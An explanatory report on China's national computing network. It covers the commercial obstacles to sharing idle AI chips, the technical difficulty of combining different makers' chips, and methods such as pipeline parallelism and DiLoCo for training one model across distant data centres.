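Li Zhaoli, who runs Inspur Cloud's government business, gave a longer list of faults in 新华网's *算力网如何迈向价值释放新阶段？* (2026): inconsistent standards, resources that are hard to schedule, too few applications, immature operating arrangements and weak coordination with green energy. Li wants planners to focus less on the amount of capacity and more on how people use it. Inspur sells cloud services to governments, so it would gain from this shift, but the list closely matches CAICT's criticism in January.

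Officials have responded mainly by pointing to monitoring. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, told CCTV News that the ministry's platform now lets the country know how much computing power it has, see its condition and track its operation. This answers one old criticism, because according to Lin the earlier problems included an unclear count of resources and out-of-date information.

It doesn't answer Xia or Wu, who were discussing whether the centres share work. Lin declares that China has entered a stage of "full-chain scheduling", but unified scheduling is still among the ministry's next steps. The National Data Administration likewise speaks of deploying its own platform faster and improving how well it matches users with machines. The critics and the authorities therefore largely agree on the facts but differ on how much credit a complete inventory deserves.

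### Why owners hold back

Hou Yu of China International Engineering Consulting Corporation, a state consultancy, expects companies to provide more than 70 per cent of the investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. If so, most new capacity will belong to organisations that have to earn a return on it. These organisations have several reasons to leave chips idle rather than rent them out at a low price, even though idle chips earn nothing.

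Selling spare computing hours cheaply can lose an owner money if regular customers then demand lower prices too. An hour of computing that DataCanvas sells for 18 yuan uses only about 0.32 yuan of electricity at Qingyang's prices, so an owner could sell spare hours at 6 yuan and still make money on them. An owner with 1,000 chips, 600 of them already rented to regular customers at 18 yuan an hour, would gain about 2,270 yuan an hour after electricity by selling the other 400 at 6 yuan. But if the regular customers saw the offer and bargained their own price down by 4 yuan, the owner would lose 2,400 yuan an hour from them. Airlines face the same problem with empty seats, so they attach inconvenient conditions to cheap tickets. Computing owners could similarly reserve the right to stop a cheap job at short notice.

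**Revenue.** The owner doesn't keep the whole 6 yuan, because the platform that found the customer takes a commission and the telecom company charges for carrying the data. Zhang Huawei of China Mobile argued in 人民日报 that the network needs established ways to match buyers with sellers and discover prices before it can run efficiently. 景, 张 and 李 also recommend policies on pricing and a unified system of measurement. Market prices seem better than a fixed national tariff, provided that the platforms publish them. A fixed tariff would make the split easy to calculate, but it would remove the discounts that draw customers to idle machines.

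Sharing computing power creates security risks for both sides. A careless or dishonest operator might copy the customer's data and model, and the machine's owner has to run a stranger's program next to the work of its regular customers. A hospital or bank may also be unable to let its data leave its premises, whatever the price. Film frames and public weather data raise few such worries, which is one more reason rendering and simulation are the easiest jobs to share.

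**Liability.** Suppose a faulty switch causes a two-week training job on 64 chips to fail on the last day, after it has used about 20,000 chip-hours, worth some 360,000 yuan at DataCanvas's price. A customer who saved the model's state every hour or so loses very little, but one who never saved it loses everything and may demand compensation. An owner who sold those hours at a third of the usual price received only 120,000 yuan, so a claim for full replacement could wipe out the profit from several jobs.

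A company's own peak hours limit how much computing power it can share. It may need 1,000 chips for its chatbot in the evening and only 400 at four in the morning. It could lend the other 600 overnight, less a reserve in case demand jumps, but would need them back before its customers return. This suits jobs that can stop and restart, but not a customer who wants the same chips for a week or a platform such as Shanghai's, which normally requires at least a year's commitment. If most chatbots are busy at the same hours, the companies running them can lend little to one another and would do better to share with businesses that have different peak hours.

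A large company can avoid most of these difficulties by sharing computing between its own departments. At night, it can run a research job on the chips that serve its chatbot, without a contract, a commission or a security review. Tang's advice that companies make better use of their own computing is consistent with this. The remaining gains from a national network come from smaller owners, who have less work of their own to keep their chips busy, and from cities that built centres before they had enough customers.

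### Vouchers and free hours

Governments and platforms try to overcome this reluctance with money. Local authorities subsidise investment in data centres and green electricity, and issue "computing vouchers" that pay part of a user's bill. Construction subsidies encourage more capacity whether or not anyone needs it, while a voucher has value only when someone runs a job.

Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for computing vouchers, according to 廉. At 18 yuan an hour, 50 million yuan buys about 2.8 million hours on a chip as fast as an A100, enough to run 317 such chips all year. Hohhot's AI capacity equals about 385,000 of them. Even if vouchers covered only a third of each bill, the programme would support less than 0.3 per cent of the city's capacity, though vouchers on this scale can help a start-up try out a distant centre.

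Vouchers can also work against a national market. A city that pays for them has reason to want them spent at local centres, even when a centre elsewhere is cheaper or less busy. In Yichang, in Hubei province, the entrepreneur Xie Chunhua told Xinhuanet that provincial and city vouchers had greatly reduced the cost of computing. The report doesn't specify where Xie could spend them. If each province restricts its vouchers to its own suppliers, the subsidies will strengthen the regional divisions that the network is meant to overcome.

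SCNet itself gives new users 200 free card-hours, ten million tokens and 500 gigabytes of storage. *国家最大算力网络接入十万卡超智融合算力池* (2026), a promotional article from 财讯网, values the package at 1,000 yuan. At that valuation, a card-hour is worth at most 5 yuan, compared with DataCanvas's 18, though SCNet's cards may be slower than an A100. Users can earn more hours by inviting friends, up to a limit of 1,000.

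The gift uses little of SCNet's capacity. The network's 250,000 cards supply six million card-hours a day, so 30,000 new users would have to spend their whole allowance to use up one day's supply. Still, SCNet is looking for customers, since it rewards users for recruiting their friends. The offer came in the same month as Cao's claim of full load, and the two are hard to reconcile unless SCNet was preparing for the 100,000-card cluster that formally opened that week.

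### Gao Wen's timetable

Peng Cheng director Gao Wen set out three stages for C2NET in Shanghai on 18 July, and they fit these commercial obstacles rather well. The fullest account is a machine-translated news item on the share-trading site Webull. It agrees with DoNews' shorter summary on the main points, but its details may contain translation errors.

The first stage brings the country's computing resources into a single real-time database, which the laboratory provides to the National Data Administration. Both accounts give Gao's figure of 70 per cent for this stage, so a reporting error is unlikely. Gao was probably using the spring ratio of 72 or 73 per cent, which new construction had made out of date by July. Measured this way, the first stage becomes less complete whenever an unmonitored data centre opens.

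In the second stage, centres would run work together for particular groups of users, but not for the general public. Gao expected this to take about five years, until roughly 2031. The groups might be departments of one manufacturer or, in the translation, "friends and merchants", which is probably a mistranslation of *youshang*, a polite Chinese word for a rival company. Starting with closed groups is sensible because companies that already deal with each other can settle prices, security and liability in a contract, without a national billing system.

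The third stage opens the network to everyone, once the second has matured and billing and management arrangements are ready. Gao said this would take more than three to five years, and perhaps ten or twenty, which would mean 2036 to 2046 if counted from 2026. The industry ministry wants its "computing internet" to take shape by 2028, so either the ministry has something much simpler in mind or one of the two timetables is badly wrong.

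Anyone can already register with SCNet or OpenI and rent a remote chip, so Gao's third stage must mean more than that. It most likely means a network where users submit jobs without choosing a supplier, any suitable centre may run them, and the owners settle the bill with each other afterwards. Mobile roaming works this way, but phone companies had common technical standards and agreed charges before it became routine, and any phone that met the standards could use the foreign network.

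## Why is it hard to make different chips work as one machine?

AI chips have no shared technical standards like those that make mobile roaming possible, so a scheduler can't simply treat the different makes of chip on OpenI's C2Net menu as one machine.

Engineers call any system with different kinds of chip "heterogeneous computing", but the term covers two tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Porting means moving a program from one kind of chip to another, and mixing means running a single job on several kinds at once. Sending whole jobs to centres that each use one maker's chips requires only porting, while combining leftover chips from several makers into one larger machine also requires mixing.

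Official targets can blur the difference between supporting several kinds of chip and combining them in one job. In its list of technologies to develop by 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) asks for a training and inference system that supports chips with at least three different instruction sets. A product could meet that target by running on three makers' chips separately.

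### The software under an AI program

A chip can carry out only the basic operations in its instruction set. Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon use different instruction sets, so a program compiled for one maker's chips will not run on another's. A compiler can produce a new version from the source code, but only if it accepts the language the programmer used. Moore Threads and some other Chinese makers therefore offer tools that closely resemble CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

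Most AI developers never write code at this level. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which uses ready-made routines called operators for steps like multiplying two tables of numbers. Chip makers' engineers tune these routines by hand for each chip design, because small choices about where to keep data can make a routine several times faster or slower. Each maker has its own version of nearly every layer of this software.

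| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend | Cambricon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language for low-level routines | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | BANG C |
| Library of tuned routines | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Operator library in CANN | CNNL |
| AI framework | PyTorch | MindSpore, or PyTorch with an adapter | PyTorch with an adapter |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | CNCL |

A framework can hide many of these differences. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory extended PyTorch to cover several makers' chips. A developer adds one line to an existing program, and the software translates more than 300 standard operations into each maker's own routines.

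This works only if the maker has already written the routine, and new models often need new ones. 新华网's *大湾区首个“国芯训国模”万卡智算集群韶关上线* (2026) reports on a cluster of more than 10,000 Ascend chips that opened in Shaoguan in July. The article says the industry's long-standing problems include a shortage of operators for new kinds of model, difficulty adapting to Chinese hardware, and unstable training of very large models.

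### Why a program can run and still be slow

If a chip lacks a routine, the framework can often build it out of simpler ones. Suppose the original routine multiplies, adds and applies a simple function while the numbers stay inside the chip. Three separate routines give the same answer, but each writes its results to memory and the next has to read them back. The chip does the same amount of arithmetic but spends much more of its time moving data.

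The size of a table can also suit a chip badly. If a chip multiplies tables in blocks of 16 rows and the program supplies 17, the software pads the table to 32 rows and wastes 47 per cent of the arithmetic on empty rows.

In *HETHUB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on five kinds of chip. The Nvidia chips did useful work at 56 per cent of their rated speed, and the other four kinds at between 29 and 45 per cent. Two chips with the same rating could therefore differ almost twofold in actual speed. Some of the gap may come from the size of the clusters and their networks, and chipmakers have had two years since then to improve their software.

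Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by rewriting routines, but this takes time. 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) reports that a Shenzhen team further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The team made the most important routines about 14 per cent faster and reached 34.9 per cent of the chips' rated speed.

That project took a month. At the final speed of 27 seconds a step, its roughly 1,500 training steps would take about 11 hours, so most of the month presumably went on preparation, tuning and tests. Later users of the same model on the same chips can reuse much of that work. But an idle centre is no use to a customer with a one-day job if the job runs an unusual program that takes weeks to port.

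Supercomputer users have had this problem for years. According to the workshop report by Guo, Peng and colleagues, American and European researchers are developing common ways to program different supercomputers. The same code can now run on several machines, but not yet at a consistent speed. China's processors are so varied that its programmers can't simply adopt these methods.

### Why the answers differ slightly

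Computers round numbers to fit a fixed number of bits, so the order of additions can change the total. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the FP16 format has only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore rounds back to 2,048, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is 2,050. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors far smaller, but two designs that add in different orders will still disagree in the last digits.

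To check whether this matters, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four kinds of chip and compared its loss, a measure of the model's errors, with the loss on an Nvidia A100. The average difference ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, within their limit of 1.5 per cent. The result is reassuring, but 300 steps are a tiny part of a full training run and might not reveal a fault that builds up slowly. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of inconsistencies between AI accelerators, covers only single devices, and communication between many cards may add more discrepancies.

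Chips also support different number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 gives up some precision for a much wider range. A value of 100,000 is within BF16's range but overflows FP16, whose largest number is 65,504. Newer formats use 8 bits, which allow at most 256 different values, or even 4 bits, which allow at most 16. A company can convert a model prepared for 4-bit circuits to run on a chip without them, but the model then takes more memory and loses the speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

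### How different makers' chips exchange results

A program that runs well on two makers' chips separately still can't use both at once. During training, chips have to combine their results repeatedly, for example by averaging the adjustments each has calculated. Each maker supplies a communication library tuned to its own hardware, and Nvidia's library can't exchange data with Huawei's.

The simplest way around this is to send data through the servers' ordinary processors. One server copies the data from its AI chip into main memory and sends it over the network, and the other server copies it onto its own chip. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *HetCCL* that these copies took more than 3.8 times as long as copies within the chips' own memory. Their software sends data directly between different makers' chips, using the network cards that all the servers have in common. It achieved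 more than six times the bandwidth of Gloo, a widely used library that sends data through the ordinary processors.

Adding results together remained a weak point. When mixed chips only had to collect data from one another, they reached 86 to 98 per cent of the slower chips' usual speed. When they also had to sum the data, they reached at most 71 per cent, because the sums still had to run in each maker's own library, which required extra transfers.

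H2 and HETHUB largely avoid such sums by dividing the model's stack of layers among the different kinds of chip. Each kind handles a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next kind, so only chips of the same kind need to sum their results. In H2's 100-billion-parameter model, the data passed on for each 4,096-token stretch of text come to about 67 megabytes, and a chip can start on the next stretch while the data are being sent.

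### Waiting for the slowest chip

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips that run at 300 TFLOPS and 1,000 that run at 150. On paper, they total 450 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). A training step that would take two seconds at that speed can take much longer if the work is badly divided among the chips.

| Division of the work | Fast chips finish after | Slow chips finish after | Effective speed | Share of the total |
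|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each group | 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 300 PFLOPS | 67% |
| Two-thirds to the fast chips | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 450 PFLOPS | 100% |
| Two-thirds to the fast chips, plus 0.2 seconds of communication | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 409 PFLOPS | 91% |

With an equal split, the 2,000 chips are no faster than the 1,000 fast ones alone. If the slower chips ran at only 100 TFLOPS, adding them and splitting the work equally would cut the speed from 300 PFLOPS to 200.

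In *HAPMoE*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 32-chip clusters that each combined two types of chip from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. When they switched off the uneven division of work, throughput fell by 15 to 44 per cent, compared with 4 to 7 per cent on clusters with a single type of chip.

Work has to be divided among the chips according to their measured speeds, because ratings can place a slower chip above a faster one. Of the four kinds in H2's tests, the one with the highest rating, 1.5 to 2 times that of an A100, processed 99.5 tokens a second per chip. Another kind, rated below the A100, processed 143.7.

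Layers come in whole numbers, so dividing them rarely balances the work exactly. *ETH* (2026) describes a system that also varies how many training examples each line of chips receives. A faster line can take more examples per step, as long as the software gives its results more weight in the average.

### Unequal memory

H2's highest-rated chip was slow largely because it had only 32 gigabytes of memory. A common training set-up uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1,600 gigabytes before the chips store any intermediate results. That would take 50 chips with 32 gigabytes each, but only 17 with 96 gigabytes.

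A faster chip may have less memory, so dividing the work by speed can conflict with dividing it by memory. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) combined chips rated at about 300 TFLOPS and 32 gigabytes with others rated at 256 TFLOPS and 64 gigabytes. These ratings match the Biren BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Dividing a 32-layer model by measured speed gave the chips with less memory 21 layers, and they ran out of memory. Dividing it by memory gave them 8 layers, which left them idle for an estimated 59 per cent of the time.

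Meng and colleagues report that this division by memory achieved 55 TFLOPS, or 35 per cent of the combined 156 that the two kinds of chip reached separately. This probably overstates the loss. By their own figures, the pair would still reach about 115 TFLOPS if waiting were the only loss. Megatron-LM, the software they built on, normally reports speed per chip. If the 55 is a per-chip average, the total for a pair is 110, or 71 per cent of the combined figure.

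A chip that is short of memory can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. MemX applies this separately to each kind of chip, so that only those short of memory do the extra work. Schedulers can't infer a chip's memory from its speed, even within one maker's range. Nvidia's H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80.

### What the mixed-chip experiments achieved

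HETHUB's best-known figure, 97.49 per cent of the theoretical maximum, comes from a cluster that combined AMD chips with a "GPU C". This was probably Huawei's Ascend, since the cluster used a library called HCCL. The figure is easy to misread because the abstract gives it after describing a different cluster of 768 chips, 128 from AMD and 640 of an unnamed kind called "GPU A".

The mixture of AMD and GPU A reached 91.75 per cent of its expected speed. On the 70-billion-parameter model, AMD's chips ran at 93.8 TFLOPS each in a cluster of their own and GPU A's at 48.1, so a mixture of one AMD chip for every five GPU A chips should average 55.7, but it averaged 51.1. Adding an AMD chip to five GPU A chips therefore contributed only about 71 per cent of the speed it had in an all-AMD cluster.

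H2's results look even better, with 768 chips of three kinds training at 109 per cent of the combined speed of three separate single-kind clusters. Mixing can increase the total speed because chips with little memory had to use slow workarounds when they trained the model alone. In the mixed cluster, the chips with the most memory took the early layers, which need it most.

That result also depended on processing three times as much text per step as each separate cluster did. With the amount of text unchanged, the 768 chips reached 90 per cent, and 1,024 chips of four kinds reached 77 per cent. By these figures, adding the fourth group of 256 chips raised the total speed by only 13 per cent. A cluster with one kind of chip would also have some of this loss, because spreading the same work over more chips leaves each with less to do between exchanges of data.

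Two experiments from 2026 used smaller models. Wang and colleagues combined Nvidia's A800 with another maker's chips, and their reported gains imply that the system ran at about 80 per cent of the chips' combined speed with four servers and 60 per cent with eight. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 98 per cent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system.

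| Experiment | Chips | Parameters in the model | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AMD and GPU A, one to five | 70 billion | 92% | Weighted average of the two kinds alone |
| Tang and colleagues | 768, three kinds | 100 billion | 90–109% | Sum of single-kind clusters |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024, four kinds | 100 billion | 77–104% | Sum of single-kind clusters |
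| Wang and colleagues | 64, two kinds | 8 billion | About 60% | Sum of single-kind clusters, scaled up |
| Hu and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia | 7 and 8 billion | Up to 98% | An all-Nvidia system |

The results in the table can't be ranked because the comparisons differ too much. But they show that mixing different chips can work on about 1,000 chips, with losses that an owner might well accept. All five results depended on software written for the purpose, and none of the four papers has an author from Peng Cheng Laboratory. The chips exchanged data over the kind of network found inside a computing centre, so the results don't cover the delay between distant sites.

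Chinese developers who can get enough chips of one kind still prefer to use one kind. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's MindSpore framework, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). That is eight times as many chips as H2 used in its test with four kinds, and it avoided the problems of mixing. Mixing makes most sense for an owner who already has several kinds in one building and can't buy more of the best one.

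### Mixing is easier for inference

A language model answers a request in two stages that suit different chips. It first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces the answer token by token, which mainly requires reading the model from memory quickly. The chips for the first stage can pass their stored results to the chips for the second, so the two kinds don't have to average anything together.

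新智元's *高端GPU一卡难求！清华团队联手国产芯破局，推理性能暴涨3倍* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese chip company Hygon and the software firm Qingcheng Jizhi. It runs the first stage of inference on Hygon's chips, which are strong in 8-bit arithmetic. It reserves scarce high-end cards, which have fast memory and 4-bit circuits, for the second stage. The companies report more than three times the performance of an equally expensive system that uses only high-end cards.

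Both companies sell parts of this system, and the result depends heavily on the price of high-end cards during a shortage. In a smaller test by Wang and colleagues, replacing one of two Nvidia chips with another maker's lowered throughput by 33 per cent, mainly because the replacement was slower. A mixed system that is slower than an all-Nvidia one can therefore still be a good purchase if the owner can't get more Nvidia chips or would have to pay far more for them.

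### Why 64-bit supercomputers add little to AI training

Scientific simulations such as weather models often need 64-bit numbers because they repeat their calculations so many times that small errors can grow. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. A 64-bit number has 53 of these and an FP16 number has 11, so the 64-bit multiplier needs about 23 times as much circuitry.

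AI chips devote most of their arithmetic circuits to short numbers. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 67 TFLOPS for multiplying tables of 64-bit numbers and is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers (FP16). A processor designed for science may gain far less from using 16-bit numbers. If it only packs four of them into the space of one 64-bit number, it becomes at most about four times as fast. If it has no 16-bit arithmetic, it has to use a longer format.

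If LineShine, the top-ranked supercomputer, ran AI work at four times its 64-bit speed, it would supply just under 9 EFLOPS, about a third of one per cent of China's AI capacity at the end of September. Even with the H100's ratio, it would supply 32 EFLOPS, little more than one per cent. Adding every supercomputing centre to the network would therefore do little for AI training, and developers would first have to port their programs to each one.

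Supercomputers are more useful alongside AI clusters than as part of them. The antibody laboratory in Zhengzhou can alternate between the two because they exchange only finished results between stages, so they don't have to run at the same speed.

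## Can one model be trained across distant centres?

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu had already trained a language model with 550 million parameters across two sites by the time C2NET went online in June 2022. In *Nebula-I*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2022) connected Baidu's cloud to the laboratory's Cloud Brain machines over internet links of at most 170 megabits a second. Two sites training a model together usually exchange an adjustment for every parameter at every step. At that speed, each exchange would have taken about 52 seconds.

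The team avoided this by choosing a model that splits into two parts with little traffic between them. A small model at one site replaced some of the words in a text, and a larger one at the other site learned to spot the replacements. Little more than the code numbers of the words had to cross the link, and training ran at 85 per cent of the speed it reached inside a single centre.

The model trained for 88,000 steps in one centre and then for 2,000 steps across both, so only about 2 per cent of the training used the link. Xiang and colleagues wrote that training a general model across clusters "remains a huge challenge". Most language models are harder to divide between centres, and their chips have to exchange far more data.

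### What the chips send one another

Developers divide training among chips in three main ways, and a large run normally combines them.

| Method | How it divides the work | What crosses the network | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and trains on different text | Gradients, one number per parameter | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each group has some of the model's layers | Intermediate results, and corrections on the way back | Once each way for every stretch of text |
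| Tensor parallelism | Each chip has a part of every layer | Partial sums | Several times per layer |

A gradient indicates which way and how much to change a parameter to reduce the model's errors on the text just processed. In data parallelism, the groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies of the model stay identical.

Qingyang has 100 Gbit/s channels to ten eastern cities, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues in *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (2025). If two centres trained a model with 100 billion parameters over a link of this speed, each would need 16 seconds per step to send the gradients, which fill 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, in 16-bit numbers. If the calculation for each step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle for 16 of every 26 seconds.

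If the centres exchange results only once every 100 steps, the 16 seconds average 0.16 seconds a step, and the chips work more than 98 per cent of the time. Faster clusters lose a larger share of their time. With ten times as many chips, each centre might finish a step in one second, and the 0.16 seconds would then take up 14 per cent of the time.

Distance hardly matters in this example, because a round trip over 1,500 kilometres adds only 15 milliseconds to the 16 seconds. It matters far more in tensor parallelism, where the chips that share a layer must add up their partial results before the next calculation can start. They typically do this twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges for each pass forward and back. At 15 milliseconds each, the exchanges add 4.8 seconds per pass, and one training step may include many passes.

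More bandwidth wouldn't help, because the 4.8 seconds is entirely the time signals take to travel back and forth. Even over 120 kilometres, 320 round trips take nearly 0.4 seconds. Tensor parallelism therefore has to stay inside one site, and preferably inside one server or a small group of them.

### Splitting the layers between two sites

Pipeline parallelism tolerates distance much better. In Tang and colleagues' 100-billion-parameter model, 67 megabytes pass between groups of layers for every 4,096 tokens of text. Sending that data over a 100 Gbit/s link would take 5.4 milliseconds, plus 7.5 milliseconds to cross 1,500 kilometres. The first site can keep working while the data travels.

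A step that covers 1,000 such stretches, or about four million tokens, sends 67 gigabytes in each direction. That takes 5.4 seconds, which fits inside a ten-second step. The traffic grows with the amount of text rather than with the number of layers at each site, so a deeper model need not increase it.

The method doesn't harm the model, because the chips do the same arithmetic as they would in one building, but it takes more time and memory. The second site sits idle until the first results arrive, and the first site has to wait for the last corrections. With two sites and 32 stretches in each pipeline, this wastes about 3 per cent of a step. The first site also has to store its intermediate results for each stretch until the corrections come back, so a longer delay uses more memory.

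A pipeline also makes each site dependent on the other. If the link fails, both sites have to stop training because neither has the whole model.

### Exchanging results less often

In data parallelism every site has a whole model, so each can train alone for a while. The simplest such method is local SGD (stochastic gradient descent is the basic training method). Each site takes many training steps on its own copy, then the sites average their parameters and continue from the average. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which phones and other devices help train a shared model without uploading their data.

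Google researchers developed the idea into DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023. It updates the model at two levels:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains for a set number of steps on its own text, using an ordinary "inner" optimiser.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its "outer gradient".
3. The sites average their outer gradients.
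4. An "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site continues from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 10, and two sites move it to 9.0 and 9.4. Their outer gradients are 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Local SGD would set the parameter to 9.2. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses momentum, which adds part of the change from earlier rounds, so it might set the parameter to 9.0 if those rounds had also lowered it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

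The longer the sites train without combining their updates, the greater the risk to the model's quality, because each copy adapts to different text and the updates may partly cancel out. If the updates from eight sites pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be about a third as long as each update. Google's newest version therefore averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, which makes the outer optimiser easier to tune and helps when there are many sites.

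In Google's tests the loss of quality was very small. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once with ordinary data parallelism and once split across eight separate groups of chips. The conventional version averaged 70.1 on a set of language tests and the split version 69.8. On image tests the split version was ahead by 0.1. Split models with two and nine billion parameters also matched conventionally trained models of the same size.

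Those runs updated each part of the model every 24 steps, so they are good evidence for exchanging results at that interval but much weaker evidence for the 100-step interval in the example above. At 24 steps, the 16-second exchange averages 0.67 seconds a step.

DiLoCo also has to store the shared parameters and the outer optimiser's momentum. For a model with 100 billion parameters, these would take up 800 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Google stores them on servers with ordinary processors, so they use none of the AI chips' scarce memory.

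### Hiding and shrinking the traffic

Exchanging less often reduces the total traffic but not its peak, because the sites still send all 200 gigabytes at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. Google's tests used 24 fragments and sent one at every step. For the 100-billion-parameter example, that is 8.3 gigabytes a step, or 6.7 Gbit/s if a step takes ten seconds. Ordinary data parallelism would need 160 Gbit/s to send all the gradients in the same time.

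The chips can also keep training while a fragment travels. In Google's tests, a site sent a fragment, trained for two more steps and then applied the reply. If each step takes ten seconds, the exchange has 20 seconds to finish before it delays training, so a 15-millisecond round trip no longer matters. The reply is slightly out of date when it arrives, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues report little effect on quality if the delay is only a few steps.

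Compression reduces the traffic further, but its effect on quality is less predictable. In a second experiment, Xiang and colleagues put the two halves of a translation model at different sites, connected by a 60 Mbit/s link. Without compression, each training step took 4.42 seconds and the finished model scored 43.2 on BLEU, which measures how closely translations match human ones on a scale of 0 to 100. Compression cut the time per step to between 0.86 and 2.10 seconds but lowered the score to between 37.5 and 41.9.

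The results were erratic. Heavier compression sometimes gave better scores than lighter compression, and models that trained for at least 2,000 steps before compression began did better than the uncompressed one. Developers would probably have to find a suitable setting for each model by trial and error.

In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) tested compression for DiLoCo by simulating four sites and 1,000 kilometres of fibre. On a toy problem with 22,000 parameters, sending five bits per number instead of 16 raised the final error by about 0.4 per cent. Four bits raised it by 1.8 per cent and three by 5.2 per cent.

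In a run 16 times as long, the penalty for four bits grew to 86 per cent. The central server was applying exact updates while the sites applied rounded ones, so their models drifted apart. When the server used the same rounded updates as the sites, the penalty disappeared. A short demonstration could easily miss this kind of fault.

Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million parameters, which worked even with one bit per number in its updates. The model was still at an early stage of training, when rough updates do less harm, so the result doesn't show how many bits a large model needs near the end. Streaming DiLoCo already uses four bits per number. That would cut the connection speed needed in the example from 6.7 Gbit/s to about 1.7 Gbit/s, which many companies could rent.

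### Links that lose no data

Chips in a cluster exchange results by RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards copy data from one machine's memory to another's without involving the processors. RDMA works badly over a link that loses data, because a common version responds to one lost packet by resending everything after it.

On a 1,500-kilometre link running at 100 Gbit/s, about 188 megabytes are in transit or awaiting confirmation at any moment. Losing one four-kilobyte packet can therefore force the sender to resend about 46,000 packets. If the link lost one packet in 100,000, resending would use nearly a third of its capacity.

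Switches inside a data centre prevent such losses by sending a pause signal upstream when their buffers (temporary stores) are filling up. Over 1,500 kilometres, data keep arriving for 15 milliseconds after a switch sends the signal, so its buffer needs room for another 188 megabytes. It also needs a reserve of the same size to keep data flowing until the sender restarts. 黄, 汪 and colleagues, in a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing and its partners, describe a method that replaces long pauses with a rapid series of very short ones and needs about half as much buffer space.

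Liu and colleagues put gateways at the exits of the data centres. Each gateway deals with congestion at its own end, so a switch no longer has to wait for a response from another city. On a 1,000-kilometre test link between Nanjing and Beijing, this raised RDMA throughput from 25 to 96 Gbit/s. Microsoft had used RDMA between sites about 80 kilometres apart in 2023.

Purple Mountain Laboratories also led development of CENI (China Environment for Network Innovations), a research network that reached 40 cities in its first phase. Bork, in *China tests CENI, its new data highway*, quotes the laboratories' chief scientist, Liu Yunjie, as saying that the network loses no packets over 13,000 kilometres and that delays vary by less than 20 microseconds, even at full load. Steady delays help synchronised training because every chip has to wait for the slowest message.

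Bork also gives a delay of less than 20 microseconds for steering a vehicle in a factory 500 kilometres away. That must be the variation in delay, since light takes 2.5 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre. The vehicle was a reasonable test of control signals, but training a large model produces far more traffic. CENI's figures show that the network could be suitable for co-training, but not that anyone has trained a large model over it.

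DiLoCo can work over a less reliable link. In Reddy's simulation, when sites missed 2 per cent of the exchanges, the final error was 0.8 per cent higher, which was within the margin of uncertainty. Missing 10 per cent raised the error by 2.4 per cent. Damaged data did much more harm than missing data. Reddy's compression method stores one scaling number for every 32 values, and an error in one bit per million in these numbers was enough to ruin the language model's training. A site should therefore discard any update that fails its error check and continue without it.

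### Recovering from failures

In ordinary data parallelism, one failed chip can stop every site, because every copy of the model must wait for all the gradients before continuing. The newest version of DiLoCo, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets the sites run independently. A central program collects updates from the sites that are ready, waits briefly for those that are nearly finished, and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text. A site that has been offline copies the current model from another site and rejoins.

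Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by simulating failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, a deliberately harsh rate. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. Eight independent groups of chips spent 88 per cent of their time on useful training, and 16 groups spent 93 per cent.

Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent for a conventional system that has to stop whenever a chip fails. The paper also reports 58 per cent for a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips, which is the fairer comparison. The advantage would also be smaller in a cluster of more ordinary size, because failures would be less frequent. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every 53 minutes.

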